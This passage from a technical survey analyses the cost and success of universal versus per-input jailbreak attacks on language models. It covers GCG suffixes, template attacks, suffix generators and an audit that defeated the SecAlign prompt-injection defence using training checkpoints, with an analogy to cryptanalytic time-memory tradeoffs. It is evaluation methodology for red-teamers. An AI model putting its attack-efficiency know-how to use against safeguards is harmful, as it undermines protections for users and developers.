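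Even then, a separate search may miss an attack that the universal search found, so the experimenter should correct for false reversals by adding the universal attack to the candidates for each input and group. The corrected success gap is the share of inputs on which only the separate search works. Chance errors tend to make this gap too large, so a corrected gap of a few points is weak evidence of a real difference. Readers can calculate the gap with and without the correction if the experimenter publishes the number of inputs on which both attacks worked, only the universal one did, only the separate one did, and neither did.

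Each extra candidate gives an attack another try, and chat models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama-2 7B with no attack, using a setting that makes replies highly random, and 83% of the requests counted as successes within 50 tries. Both kinds of attack therefore need the same number of sampled replies per input, or the difference in their success rates will partly reflect the number of tries.

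### Measuring the cost of an attack

The number of queries is a poor measure of an attack's compute, because a step of GCG takes many passes through the model, while a prompt template needs only one reply. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Passing L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2·N·L FLOPs. For 100 tokens and 7 billion parameters, this is 1.4 trillion FLOPs, or 1.4 TFLOPs. A GCG step with 128 candidate suffixes, the setting in their experiments, takes about as much compute as 131 such passes, or 183 TFLOPs, before the model writes any reply.

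Each attack could take up to ten steps on each request. The risk after each step is the share of requests broken so far. Plotting the risk against the average computation used per request up to that step gives a risk-compute curve. The compute-to-threshold measure, C@τ, is the average computation at which the risk first reaches τ, or infinity if it never does.

For τ = 50%, on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, the results for three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 were:

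| Model size | GCG, TFLOPs to 50% | Templates, TFLOPs to 50% | GCG, success in ten steps | Templates, success in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

At each step, the template attack picks at random from eight fixed ways to disguise a request, so it amounts to a small library of universal attacks. GCG builds a new suffix for each request. The table therefore compares universal and input-specific attacks on the same requests with the same judge, although Ehghaghi and colleagues don't present it that way. On the largest model, GCG needed 17.5 times as much computation as the templates to reach 50%.

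The comparison favours the templates in two ways. Ten steps is very few for GCG, which usually runs for 500. And the cost per request leaves out the work of the people who devised the templates. For a reusable attack, the full cost per target is

U/n + online cost,

where U is the cost of the universal search and n is the number of targets. A universal attack thus has a different risk-compute curve for each n.

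A threshold can also hide how close an attack came to reaching it. Ehghaghi and colleagues built GCG suffixes on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, where success levelled off at 15%. C@50% is infinite for that attack, but also for two attacks that succeeded on 31% and 42% of requests against a version of Tulu 3. The whole curve is therefore worth publishing, even when a single number is convenient.

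### Finding an attack and sampling replies

The evaluation toolkit *AdversariaLLM* (2025) records the compute used to find an attack prompt separately from the compute used to sample replies to it. A combined total would hide the fact that GCG uses nearly all its compute to find a prompt, while Best-of-N jailbreaking, which tries many slightly altered copies of a request, uses nearly all of its compute for sampling.

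The split matters even more for a comparison of universal and input-specific attacks, because reuse saves only the cost of finding the attack.

According to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), one optimization step can take up to about 100 times as much computation as sampling one more reply. For a fixed amount of computation, attacks worked best when they sampled close to 500 replies, the largest number tested. Experiments that sample one reply per suffix may therefore understate what either kind of attacker could do with the same computation. Sampling more replies could also change the success gap, since it helps most on requests where an attack works occasionally.

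Both arms of an experiment also need to use the same software. Some GCG implementations accept token sequences that no typed text can produce, because tokens merge where the suffix meets the rest of the prompt. *AdversariaLLM* reports that correcting this and related errors raised success rates by up to 28%. A universal suffix follows a different last word in each request, so these merges could affect it on only some requests.

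### The break-even number of targets

Let p_u be the success rate of the universal attack and p_s that of separate searches. Over n targets, the universal attacker spends U and can expect n·p_u successes. The input-specific attacker spends n·c and can expect n·p_s. Their costs per success are equal when

U / (n·p_u) = c / p_s, which gives n = U·p_s / (c·p_u).

The universal attack takes less compute per success when there are more targets than this. Suppose U equals 25 single searches. On Vicuna, the 2023 GCG success rates were 99% for separate searches and 98% for the universal suffix, so the break-even point is about 25 targets. On Llama-2, the rates were 56% and 84%, so it is about 17. It is lower partly because the separate searches often failed. If they had also succeeded 84% of the time with the same compute, the break-even point would be 25 again.

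The break-even point can also be much higher. On the standard HarmBench requests, separate suffixes broke Llama-2 70B on 36% of requests and a shared suffix on 5.5%. If U again equaled 25 single searches, reuse would be more efficient only beyond about 164 targets. For Jev, the query limits of Liu and colleagues also make U at most 25 times c, which gives a break-even point of about 19 documents. This estimate is rough because their searches stop as soon as they succeed. Even so, the attacker has little at stake, since 2,000 queries about an email cost around 10 cents.

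Sampling costs change the result if they are large. If each try costs q, the break-even point becomes

n = U / [ p_u·(c + q)/p_s − q ].

When the bracketed term is zero or negative, reuse never saves effort, because the universal attacker's failed tries take at least as much as a new search would. If c = 99q, this happens when the universal attack succeeds at most a hundredth as often as separate searches.

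Compute per success is the wrong measure for an attacker who wants to break as many targets as possible. That attacker can try the universal suffix on all n targets and search separately only where it fails. The total compute is U + (1 − p_u)·n·c, where U is the compute needed to find the universal suffix, p_u is its success rate, and c is the compute for one separate search. This approach takes less compute than searching separately for every target once n exceeds U/(c·p_u), or about 30 targets at the Llama-2 rates. It also breaks at least as many targets.

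For deployed systems, FAR.AI's cost formula estimates something like U for prompt templates, but nobody has published a matching c.

### How much a library covers

The coverage of a library is the share of inputs on which at least one of its k attacks works. Each new attack can add only inputs that the others missed, so later attacks tend to add less. A common shortcut estimates coverage as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate of one attack. By this estimate, five attacks that each work on half of the inputs would cover 97%.

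The shortcut assumes that every input is equally hard. Suppose instead that half of the inputs fall to 90% of the attacks in a large pool, and the other half fall to 10%. The average attack still works on half of the inputs, but five attacks drawn at random cover only about 70%, because nearly all the failures fall on the same hard inputs. In general, if θ is the share of attacks in the pool that work on an input, the expected coverage is

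1 − average of (1 − θ)^k.

The average of (1 − θ)^k is at least (1 − p)^k, where p is the average θ, so the shortcut can overstate the coverage of a randomly drawn library but never understate it.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the same effect for repeated random tries. It assumes that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after N tries then falls roughly as N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are very hard. With α = 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many tries. The paper uses 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

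The ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random small edits to the request did worse than a competing method on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. Comparing attacks on one try (k = 1) therefore doesn't show which ones make the better library.

Some requests may never break. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), success rates cluster at two extremes, with some requests breaking on nearly every draw and many not breaking in any of 100 draws. A single Beta curve fitted these data badly, so the study added a separate group of requests with θ = 0. Coverage cannot exceed the share of requests outside that group, however many attacks of the same kind the library holds.

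The 2023 GCG suffixes provide a small test of the shortcut. On GPT-4, three of them succeeded 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of the time, which would give 65% coverage if their failures were independent. Together with a fourth, they covered only 46.9%. On PaLM-2, however, the four together did about as well as independence would predict.

An attacker who chooses the library deliberately can get higher coverage than the shortcut gives. In the two-class networks described in the theory section, each class has its own perturbation that works on it, so two perturbations cover every input, while the shortcut gives 75%. A practical method is to start with the attack that works on the most inputs, then repeatedly add the one that works on the most remaining inputs. This always reaches at least 63% of the coverage of the best library of the same size from the same pool. The guarantee holds only for the inputs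 used in the selection, so the published coverage should be measured on the test set.

### An audit of prompt-injection defences

A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in material the model is only supposed to process, such as an email it has to summarize. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues attacked models trained with SecAlign, a defence that teaches a model to ignore such instructions. They started with a suffix that worked on the undefended model, then adapted it to one checkpoint after another (versions saved during the defence training) until it worked on the final model. Developers have these checkpoints, but outside attackers usually don't.

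They built separate suffixes for 50 prompts. For the universal attack, they built one suffix on ten prompts and tested it on 198 others. Ordinary GCG got the same number of steps for comparison:

| Defended model | Ordinary GCG, separate | Ordinary GCG, universal | With checkpoints, separate | With checkpoints, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 12% | 0% | 88% | 75.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 22% | 3.0% | 96% | 89.9% |
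| Qwen2 1.5B | 32% | 3.5% | 84% | 78.3% |

A tester who used only ordinary GCG would conclude that universal suffixes hardly work on these models. The better search narrowed the gap in success rate between universal and separate suffixes from 19 to 6 points on Mistral and from about 29 to 6 on Qwen2. On Llama-3, the gap stayed close to 12 points, but the universal suffix went from useless to nearly as good as separate ones. Running two searches for the same number of steps therefore doesn't guarantee that they come equally close to the best attack.

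Yang and colleagues also report that success against Llama-3 is almost certain with five attempts. This is the chance that a single suffix works on at least one of five different prompts, not the coverage of five suffixes. They calculated it from the single-prompt success rate, as 1 − (1 − 0.753)^5 = 99.9%, and did not measure it directly.

The calculation is sound if the five prompts are independent draws from the same population as the test prompts. On 500 prompts from a different dataset, the same suffix worked 40% of the time, which would make the chance of at least one success in five prompts 92%. If an application sends nearly the same prompt every time, the attempts will succeed or fail together, and five may work little more often than one.

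In the audit, lengthening the universal suffix for Llama-3 from 20 tokens to 25 and 30 lowered its held-out success from 75.3% to 64.1% and 45.5%, although all three suffixes worked on all ten prompts used to build them. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer suffixes overfit. A budget of up to 30 tokens also allows the 20-token suffix, so an evaluator plotting the curve should keep it as a candidate and use the selection set to choose among the three.

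### Errors in the success rates

A success rate from a small sample is imprecise. If an attack works on 54 of 72 requests, the pass mark on the FAR.AI leaderboard, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 64% to 84%. This is the Wilson interval, which for a measured rate p on n inputs, with z = 1.96, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

Unlike the simplest confidence interval formula, the Wilson interval remains usable when an attack never or always works. If a suffix fails on all 198 test prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from 0% to 1.9%.

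The interval for the gap between two attacks' success rates is wider than the interval for either rate. In the audit, the gap of about 13 points on Llama-3 has a 95% interval from roughly zero to 22 points, mainly because there were only 50 separate searches. Testing both attacks on the same inputs usually narrows the interval, because neither attack gets easier inputs than the other. Adding test inputs doesn't reduce the variation between runs of the universal search. Measuring that variation requires repeating the whole search from new starting points.

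Judges add errors that a larger sample can't remove. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of true successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If both kinds of attack have the same TPR and FPR, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. A judge with a TPR of 65% and an FPR of 5% would shrink a gap of 20 points to 12.

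*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled replies. Three general chat models used as judges recognized between 6% and 65% of the true successes. A classifier trained for the task recognized 97%, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was not a true success.

The judge's errors can also differ between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They suggest that suffixes made of nonsense text may cause more false successes, because the model rambles and the judge mistakes this for compliance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found that replies to some types of attack were considerably harder to judge than others. Researchers can correct for this by hand-labelling a sample of replies from each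 kind of attack, estimating TPR and FPR for each, and solving the formula for α.

Searching through many candidates creates a further bias. If a tester tries 100 suffixes on the same 50 inputs, and each has a true success rate of 50%, the best will score about 68% by luck. The protocol avoids this bias by choosing the suffix on a separate selection set, then scoring it again on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

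Separate searches have a similar problem, because stopping at the first reply the judge accepts gives the judge hundreds of chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of 500 failed candidates 99% of the time. A suffix can also succeed by luck when the target model's output varies. Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical queries, so Liu and colleagues sent each winning suffix three more times and kept it only if it flipped the answer at least twice. Of the 58 suffixes that passed, 50 also worked on at least six of ten new queries.

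### An invented example

Suppose a researcher tests suffixes on one chat model, with 200 test requests and 100 building requests. All the numbers in this example are invented. The researcher gives the universal search as much total computation as the 200 separate searches, and counts these successes among the 200 test requests:

| Maximum length | Separate searches | Universal suffix | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
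| 5 tokens | 60 | 16 | 64 |
| 10 tokens | 110 | 50 | 120 |
| 20 tokens | 140 | 100 | 160 |
| 40 tokens | 150 | 150 | 180 |

At 40 tokens, the raw success gap is zero. But the separate searches succeeded on 30 requests where the universal suffix failed, so the corrected gap is 30/200, or 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 21. At 20 tokens, the corrected gap is 30 points.

The universal suffix needs 40 tokens to reach 75% success. The corrected input-specific curve passes 60% at 10 tokens and 80% at 20, so by linear interpolation it reaches 75% at 17.5 tokens. The budget ratio at 75% success is 40/17.5, or about 2.3. Without the correction, the input-specific attack would also need 40 tokens, and the ratio would be 1.

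The researcher then fixes the length at 20 tokens and varies the sharedness, again adding the universal suffix to every group's candidates:

| Requests sharing a suffix | Successes on those requests | Successes of a suffix built on that many other requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 (80%) | 24 (12%) |
| 5 | 140 (70%) | 50 (25%) |
| 25 | 120 (60%) | 86 (43%) |
| 100 | 108 (54%) | 100 (50%) |

The fitted and held-out curves approach each other, which suggests that the best universal suffix of this length works on roughly half of all requests. Sampling error alone could shift that estimate by about 7 points either way. Most of the measured drop in success rate, 20 points, occurs by the time 25 requests share a suffix.

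Since the universal search took as much compute as 200 separate searches, the break-even point at 20 tokens is 200 × 0.70/0.50, or 280 targets. The researcher also builds a second and a third universal suffix, each with the same amount of compute. They work on 90 and 80 of the test requests, but add only 30 and 10 new ones. Together, the three suffixes cover 140 requests, or 70%, whereas 167 would be expected if their successes were independent. Trying the suffixes in order takes 1.85 tries per request on average.

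The library of three suffixes now matches the raw success rate of the separate searches, but it takes as much effort as 600 of them, so it breaks even only at 600 targets. For an attacker with 400 targets, one shared suffix would take less effort per success than separate searches, while using all three would take more effort per success than separate searches.

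## Comparison with time-memory tradeoffs in cryptanalysis

Codebreakers have long used reusable attacks too. They do one long computation in advance, store part of the result, and use it to recover many secret keys quickly. Known formulas relate the amount they store to the computation still needed for each key. If universal attacks obeyed a similar formula, researchers could predict how much per-input searching a stored attack replaces.

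### Searching for a key

Suppose a cipher has N possible keys, and the attacker can get a known message encrypted under the secret key. Let f(K) be the ciphertext of that message under key K. Computing f(K) from K takes one encryption, but recovering K from f(K), called function inversion, amounts to breaking the cipher.

Let S be the number of words the attacker stores, and T the number of steps needed once the target is known. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, starts from two extremes:

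- Exhaustive search tries every key, so T = N and S is about 1.
- A full table lists every ciphertext with its key, so S = N and T is about 1.

Neither S nor T includes the offline work of filling the table, which takes N encryptions.

### Hellman's chains

Hellman found a compromise between the extremes. His example was DES, then the US encryption standard, which has 56-bit keys and 64-bit ciphertexts. Dropping 8 bits from a ciphertext turns it into another key, so the attacker can apply f again and again. The precomputation has three steps:

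1. Pick m random starting keys.
2. Apply f to each of them t times, which gives m chains of keys.
3. Store the first and last key of each chain, and discard everything in between.

Given a target f(K), the attacker checks whether it matches a stored endpoint. If it doesn't, the attacker applies f to it and checks again, up to t times. If there is a match, the chain with that endpoint may contain K, so the attacker recomputes it from its stored start. If f(K) appears in the chain, K is the key just before it. Most matches are false alarms, in which the target's chain has merged with a stored chain that doesn't contain K. The attacker then continues searching.

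One table of m chains covers up to mt keys, stores m pairs, and takes about t steps to search. Exhaustive search would cover only t keys in t steps, and a plain table of m entries would cover only m keys.

The number of useful chains in a table is limited because chains merge. If two chains reach the same key, they stay identical from then on. The m existing chains of length t hold mt keys, so a new chain is expected to hit one of those keys about mt²/N times. Merging therefore becomes common once mt² reaches N. Hellman calculated that about 80% of the entries are still distinct at that point.

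A table of that size covers only about one key in t. The attacker therefore builds t tables, each with a different rule for turning ciphertexts into keys, so that chains in different tables don't merge. The totals are

S = mt, T = t², with mt² = N,

and therefore

T·S² = t²·(mt)² = (mt²)² = N².

This curve, like the others below, leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Doubling the storage cuts the online time to a quarter.

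### The balanced point for a 56-bit key

For DES, N is 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. The balanced choice is m = t = N^(1/3), or about 416,000, which gives

S = T = N^(2/3) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹.

At 14 bytes per pair of keys, the tables take up about 2.4 terabytes. They would contain the right key only about 55% of the time, because t tables that each cover 0.8/t of the keys leave about e^(−0.8) of the keys uncovered. Tripling the number of tables would raise the coverage to 91%, but would also triple the storage and time. Hellman checked the method on a version of DES with a 10-bit key, where 20 tables covered 81.3% of the keys.

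The precomputation takes as much work as one exhaustive search, so the method saves work overall from about the second or third key. Hellman estimated that a $4 million machine, after a year of preparation, would find each key for about $10, compared with $5,000 for exhaustive search.

Such tables now exist for DES keys in an outdated login protocol. Losby (2026), in *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1*, announced a public set and reported that they can recover a key in under 12 hours on hardware costing less than $600. According to Knecht (2026), in *Into The Rainbow*, the tables hold about 549 billion chains of 881,689 keys each and take up 8.8 terabytes. They are rainbow tables, a later design that uses a different rule at every step of a chain, so two chains merge only if they reach the same key at the same position.

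Following a target from every possible position to the end of a chain takes about 3.9 × 10¹¹ steps. Both S and T are therefore within about a factor of three of Hellman's balanced point. The product T·S² is about 23 times N², mostly because the chains overlap so much that they contain 6.7 times as many entries as there are keys. Knecht recovered a key in about an hour with one consumer graphics card. Looking up endpoints in the tables took about 45 minutes of that, though the formula treats lookup time as negligible.

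### Arbitrary functions and the lower bound

Hellman's curve assumes that f behaves like a random function. If f instead sends a tenth of all keys to the same value, almost every long chain soon reaches that value, and the chains are identical afterwards. Fiat and Naor solved this problem in 1991. Their algorithm first stores about S random keys with their outputs, as *Improved Time-Space Tradeoffs for 3SUM-Indexing* (Dinur and Golovnev, 2025) explains. Any very common output is almost certain to be on this list, and the chains can then avoid it.

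Let q be the probability that two random keys have the same output. Fiat and Naor's method achieves

T·S² = N³·q.

For a random function, q is about 1/N, which gives Hellman's curve. For an arbitrary function, avoiding the listed outputs reduces q to about 1/S, and the curve becomes

T·S³ = N³.

*Revisiting Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion* improves on this for attackers with more time than storage. Such an attacker can regenerate the list from a shared random seed instead of storing it, which gives the tradeoff T²·S² = N³.

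All of these are upper bounds: they describe what known methods achieve. In 1990, Yao proved a lower bound of S·T ≥ N, which holds for every method, up to small factors. The balanced points show how far apart the bounds are:

| Result | Curve | Balanced S = T | For N = 2⁵⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, random functions | T·S² = N² | N^(2/3) | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Fiat and Naor, any function | T·S³ = N³ | N^(3/4) | 4.4 × 10¹² |
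| Yao, lower bound | T·S = N | N^(1/2) | 2.7 × 10⁸ |

At 56 bits, Hellman's method needs about 640 times as much time and storage as the lower bound. The bound is tight for permutations, functions that send every key to a different value, because their chains can't merge. *Lower Bounds on the Time/Memory Tradeoff of Function Inversion* (Chawin, Haitner and Mazor, 2021) calls closing the gap for other functions a long-standing open question. It proves much stronger lower bounds for restricted methods, such as those whose stored data are a linear function of f's table of values.

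A stronger bound for all methods may be out of reach for now. *The Function-Inversion Problem* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan, 2019) shows that any significant improvement on Yao's bound would also settle hard questions about circuit size.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

*Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime* (Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul, 2026) was the first paper to match Yao's bound for general functions, but only near the full-table extreme, which leaves the gap around the balanced point open. Its method shrinks the table by a factor of t and inverts in a number of steps proportional to t, for t up to about log N/log log N. For a 56-bit key, the largest such t gives a table roughly ten times smaller than the full one.

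Other work exploits the structure of particular functions. Dinur and Golovnev studied how to prepare a list of n numbers so that, given a target, one can quickly find two that add up to it. The best earlier method applied Fiat and Naor's algorithm unchanged. Dinur and Golovnev broke the function into about n smaller ones and achieved T·S = n^2.5, where T is the query time and S is the storage. This is an improvement when S lies between n^1.5 and n^1.75. With a million numbers and storage of 10¹⁰, a query takes about 100,000 steps instead of a million. They knew of no earlier work that had used a problem's structure to improve on Fiat and Naor's method.

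In *Function Inversion Reporting* (2026), Dinur and colleagues gave a method for finding every key that produces a target, which takes a time of

T = N³·q/S² + (N/S)·(number of such keys).

At Hellman's balanced point for DES, the first term is about 1.7 × 10¹¹ steps, and each matching key adds about 416,000 more. Finding all the matching keys therefore takes hardly more steps than finding one, unless there are very many.

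The exponents also depend on the problem. The discrete logarithm problem is to find the exponent d, given g^d in a group of N elements. Dinur, Keller and Marmor (2025) recount in *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* that the best general methods with precomputation achieve S·T² = N. With N = 2⁵⁶, the balanced point is about 416,000, compared with 170 billion for a random function. Cryptanalysis therefore has no single curve that we could expect attacks on models to follow.

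### Matching the terms

The parts of the two problems correspond roughly as follows:

| Function inversion | Attacks on a model |
|---|---|
| The function f | The target model |
| A value to invert | A request or an image |
| A key that produces the value | A suffix or perturbation that works on the input |
| Precomputation | The search for a universal attack |
| Stored words, S | The universal attack or attack library |
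| Online steps, T | Searching and trying attacks for one input |
| Number of keys, N | Unclear |

Universal attacks partly resemble time-memory tradeoffs. In both cases, the offline work is worthwhile only if there are enough targets, and it loses its value if the function or model changes. Password systems use this to their advantage by salting, which mixes a random value into each password so an attacker needs a new table for every value. A model update can similarly make a suffix ineffective, though some attacks still work on the new version.

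Keys and suffixes match much less closely. Many keys can solve the same target, but each key K produces only one value, f(K), so it can solve only one target. A stored list of 1,000 keys solves at most 1,000 targets unless the attacker computes further keys from it. A single suffix, however, can work on any number of requests, which is what makes an attack universal.

An attacker who tries a library of stored suffixes in a fixed order learns nothing from a failure about what to try next. Golovnev and colleagues study the equivalent strategy in function inversion, called guess-and-check, and prove that making T guesses among N keys requires on the order of N·log(N/T) bits of storage. Reducing the guesses to a thousandth of N still takes about 10 bits per key. Hellman's much better tradeoff depends on computing each step from the previous one. GCG resembles Hellman's method more than a library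 does, because each round starts from the best suffix so far.

### Three candidates for N

One could take N to be the number of possible attacks. For 20-token suffixes from a vocabulary of 32,000, this is 32,000²⁰, or about 2²⁹⁹. Exhaustive search would then take around 10⁹⁰ tries, but GCG often succeeds within 256,000. Many different suffixes work on the same request, and the attacker can use the gradient to guide the search, which is impossible with a random function.

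N could also be the number of inputs, but then the comparison fits only when the table is full. A full table would hold one suffix for every request, much as a codebreaker's table holds one key for every ciphertext. Without any stored data, the time to invert a random function grows in proportion to N, whereas the time to search for a suffix for one request doesn't depend on how many other requests there are. There is also no fixed list of all the requests a person might write.

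The third candidate for N is the number of tries a separate search needs without stored data. It can be measured, and it at least gives the right T when S is zero. On Jev, half of the successful separate searches needed more than 1,380 queries. But this N varies between inputs, falls whenever someone invents a better search, and is undefined for an input on which no search succeeds. It can also be too small for the bounds to matter. A suffix of 20 tokens holds 300 bits, more than a fifth of 1,380, so Yao's bound would allow it to work on a good share of inputs even without shared structure.

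### Three hundred bits

Suffix size provides a way to compare the two problems without settling on N. A 20-token suffix holds 20 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 299 bits. In 2023, one GCG suffix of this length worked on 84% of held-out requests to Llama-2, and another worked on 98% of those to Vicuna, with one try per request.

For a random function, such a short piece of advice is almost worthless. The lower bound also covers methods that succeed on only a fraction ε of targets. Chung, Liao and Qian (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Function Inversion with Quantum Advice*, give it as

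S·T ≥ ε·N, and so ε ≤ S·T/N,

with S in bits and small factors left out. For a 56-bit key, 300 bits of advice and ten steps could solve at most about 4 targets in 100 trillion.

Under the bound, 300 bits and a single step can reach 84% success only if N is at most 300/0.84, or about 360. Measured by this suffix, Llama-2 was no harder to attack than a random function with a few hundred keys. The figure is rough because logarithmic factors matter when N is so small, and the automatic scoring in 2023 probably counted some failures as successes. Neither correction could bring N close to 2⁵⁶.

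The proof of the lower bound shows why a random function is different. If a short piece of advice made it possible to invert f at many points, one could write down f in fewer bits than its full table by leaving out some entries and recovering them with the advice. A random function can't be compressed this way, because its value at one key carries no information about its value at any other.

A trained model is far from random in this sense, because the same parameters process every request and training rewards treating similar inputs alike. A weakness on one request is therefore likely to appear on others. In Gemma2, for example, the strongest suffixes worked by dominating the tokens just before the reply, which doesn't depend much on the content of the request.

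Hellman's precomputation evaluates f about N times, so the tables can contain information about nearly every target. The universal suffix search on Llama-2 used only 25 requests, none of them among the 100 held-out requests. The suffix therefore could not store information specific to the held-out requests, even though it has room for three bits about each. Precomputation on 25 values of a random function would likewise help with only those 25.

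Hellman noted that structure in f can make his problem easier. If f formed a single cycle through all the keys, S = T = N^(1/2) would be enough, and if f(K) were K, breaking the cipher would be trivial. A universal attack that works on most inputs is closer to these special cases than to the random function on which he based his tradeoff curve.

### Partial success, budgets and missing bounds

A key is either right or wrong, and the attacker can usually check it with one more encryption. False alarms in Hellman's method add at most about 50% to the computation, and the attacker can rule out all of them. By contrast, a jailbreak may produce a partly useful answer, work on only some of the sampled replies, or fool the judge, so T depends on what counts as success and how often the attacker checks.

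Cryptanalysis also has nothing that corresponds to the perturbation budget. A shared perturbation that fails will often work if the attacker makes it larger, but a wrong key won't. Hellman's curve therefore has no variable for the budget ratio. To compare the two fields, an experimenter has to fix the budget and the success rate and compare only storage and time.

Attacks on real models also have no counterpart to Yao's bound. The risk inequality limits how well the best universal attack can do relative to the best input-specific ones, but it doesn't limit how quickly an attacker can find either. The theorem on transferable attacks also contains a square root, but it relates attackers' computing resources to defenders', not storage to time. Without such a bound, a researcher who measured a steep tradeoff curve for suffixes couldn't tell whether it reflected a real limit or a poor search method.

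### Between a fixed attack and a fresh search

The tradeoff curve for attacks on models has a fixed attack at one end, which needs no search for each input, and a separate search for each input at the other, which stores nothing. Attackers can combine the two in several ways to reach points between these ends.

The simplest method is to start each separate search from a universal attack, much as the ROOM method for images starts from a pattern computed offline. Placing such a method on the tradeoff curve would require measuring how the online time changes as the attacker stores more patterns.

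An attacker could also store a dictionary, a set of directions to mix in different proportions for each image. In the simplest case, the dictionary holds one direction and the attacker chooses only its sign. On the two-class networks from the theory section, a second try with the opposite sign can double the success rate without more storage.

A dictionary of 100 directions for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels would hold about 15 million numbers, and the online search would have to find 100 coefficients instead of 150,528 changes to pixel values. An attacker with white-box access wouldn't save much computation per step, because one gradient calculation covers all the pixels. The saving could be large for an attacker who can only query the model and has to estimate the effect of each coefficient or pixel value separately.

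For text, an attacker can train a generator, a language model that writes suffixes for any request it receives. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, trained one on the successful suffixes from separate GCG searches and compared it with GCG on 100 new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. An attack succeeded if at least one of the suffixes it tried on a request worked:

| Method | Suffixes tried per request | Requests broken | Time for all 100 requests |
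|---|---|---|---|
| Separate searches, final suffix | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| Separate searches, all candidates | 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
| One universal suffix | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| Library from the universal search | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| Generator | 50 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| Generator | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |
| Generator | 1,000 | 100% | 35 minutes |

The results for separate searches are misleadingly low. Liao and Sun drew 56 of the 100 requests from a group on which separate searches had failed, even with every candidate tested. On 30 requests chosen at random, the final suffix of a separate search worked 20% of the time and a universal suffix worked 23% of the time. Testing all the saved candidates raised these rates to 77% and 83%, so the large difference in the table comes mainly from the choice of requests.

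The times apparently exclude testing, since the figure stays at 122 hours whether one suffix is tried or 192,000. They also exclude the time needed to prepare the generator offline. Liao and Sun collected its training data by running separate searches on 445 requests, which would take about 540 hours at the speed in the table, not counting training.

The generator lies between the two ends. It tailors suffixes to each request, and writing 200 of them takes about 4 seconds, compared with 73 minutes for a separate search. But the tailoring seems to add little. On the same requests, the library of 257 universal suffixes succeeded almost as often with a similar number of tries.

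The library also takes far less storage than the generator. It needs about 77,000 bits, while the generator's 7 billion parameters take roughly 10¹¹ bits at 16 bits each. Most of those parameters come from a general language model that anyone can download, so it isn't obvious how many of them should count toward S. Cryptanalysts don't have this problem, because S in their formulas includes every stored bit that depends on f, and a random function is unrelated to existing data.

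### Fitting a power law

Hellman's curve is a power law, so it appears as a straight line with slope −2 when T is plotted against S on logarithmic scales. The points above can't be used to look for such a line because they differ in success rate, type of storage and number of tries.

A library combined with separate searches would give a cleaner test. The attacker tries k stored suffixes in turn and starts a separate search only if all of them fail. Let u(k) be the share of requests that survive the whole library, and let a separate search cost as much as c tries. The average online time is then

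T(k) = average number of tries + c·u(k).

In the model of repeated attempts by Feng, Liu and colleagues, the share of unbroken requests falls roughly as k^(−α). If the suffixes in the library behave like independent draws from one pool, u(k) should fall in the same way. For as long as separate searches account for most of the cost, this gives

T·k^α = constant.

That would be a power law too, but with a different slope. If α is 0.5, four times as many suffixes would halve the online time, whereas on Hellman's curve four times as much storage cuts it to a sixteenth. The online time would also stop falling early, when k reaches about α·c, because one more suffix adds a try for each surviving request and saves a search for a share α/k of them. With α = 0.5 and searches that take 1,000 tries, this happens at about 500 suffixes. If some requests resist every suffix in the pool, it happens even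 sooner.

The generator's results suggest that a power law will be hard to recognise. With 50, 100 and 200 suffixes per request, it failed on 17, 7 and 1 of the 100 requests. A power law would reduce the failures by the same factor at each doubling, but here the factors are 2.4 and 7. The curve may steepen, but the second factor depends on a single request. If the true factor were 2.4 both times, about three failures would be expected at 200 suffixes, and there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing at most one.

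A convincing test would need libraries of 1, 4, 16 and so on up to about 1,000 suffixes, all for one model, with the same length limit and the same judge. For each size, the experimenter would record the coverage on held-out requests and the average computation per request, T, including separate searches for the requests that no suffix in the library breaks. The final success rate would have to stay the same, because an attacker can also lower T by giving up on more requests. If 10 of 500 requests (2%) survive the library, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. That is accurate enough to distinguish a slope of −0.5 from −2 over a thousandfold range of library sizes, though perhaps not a straight line from a gentle curve.

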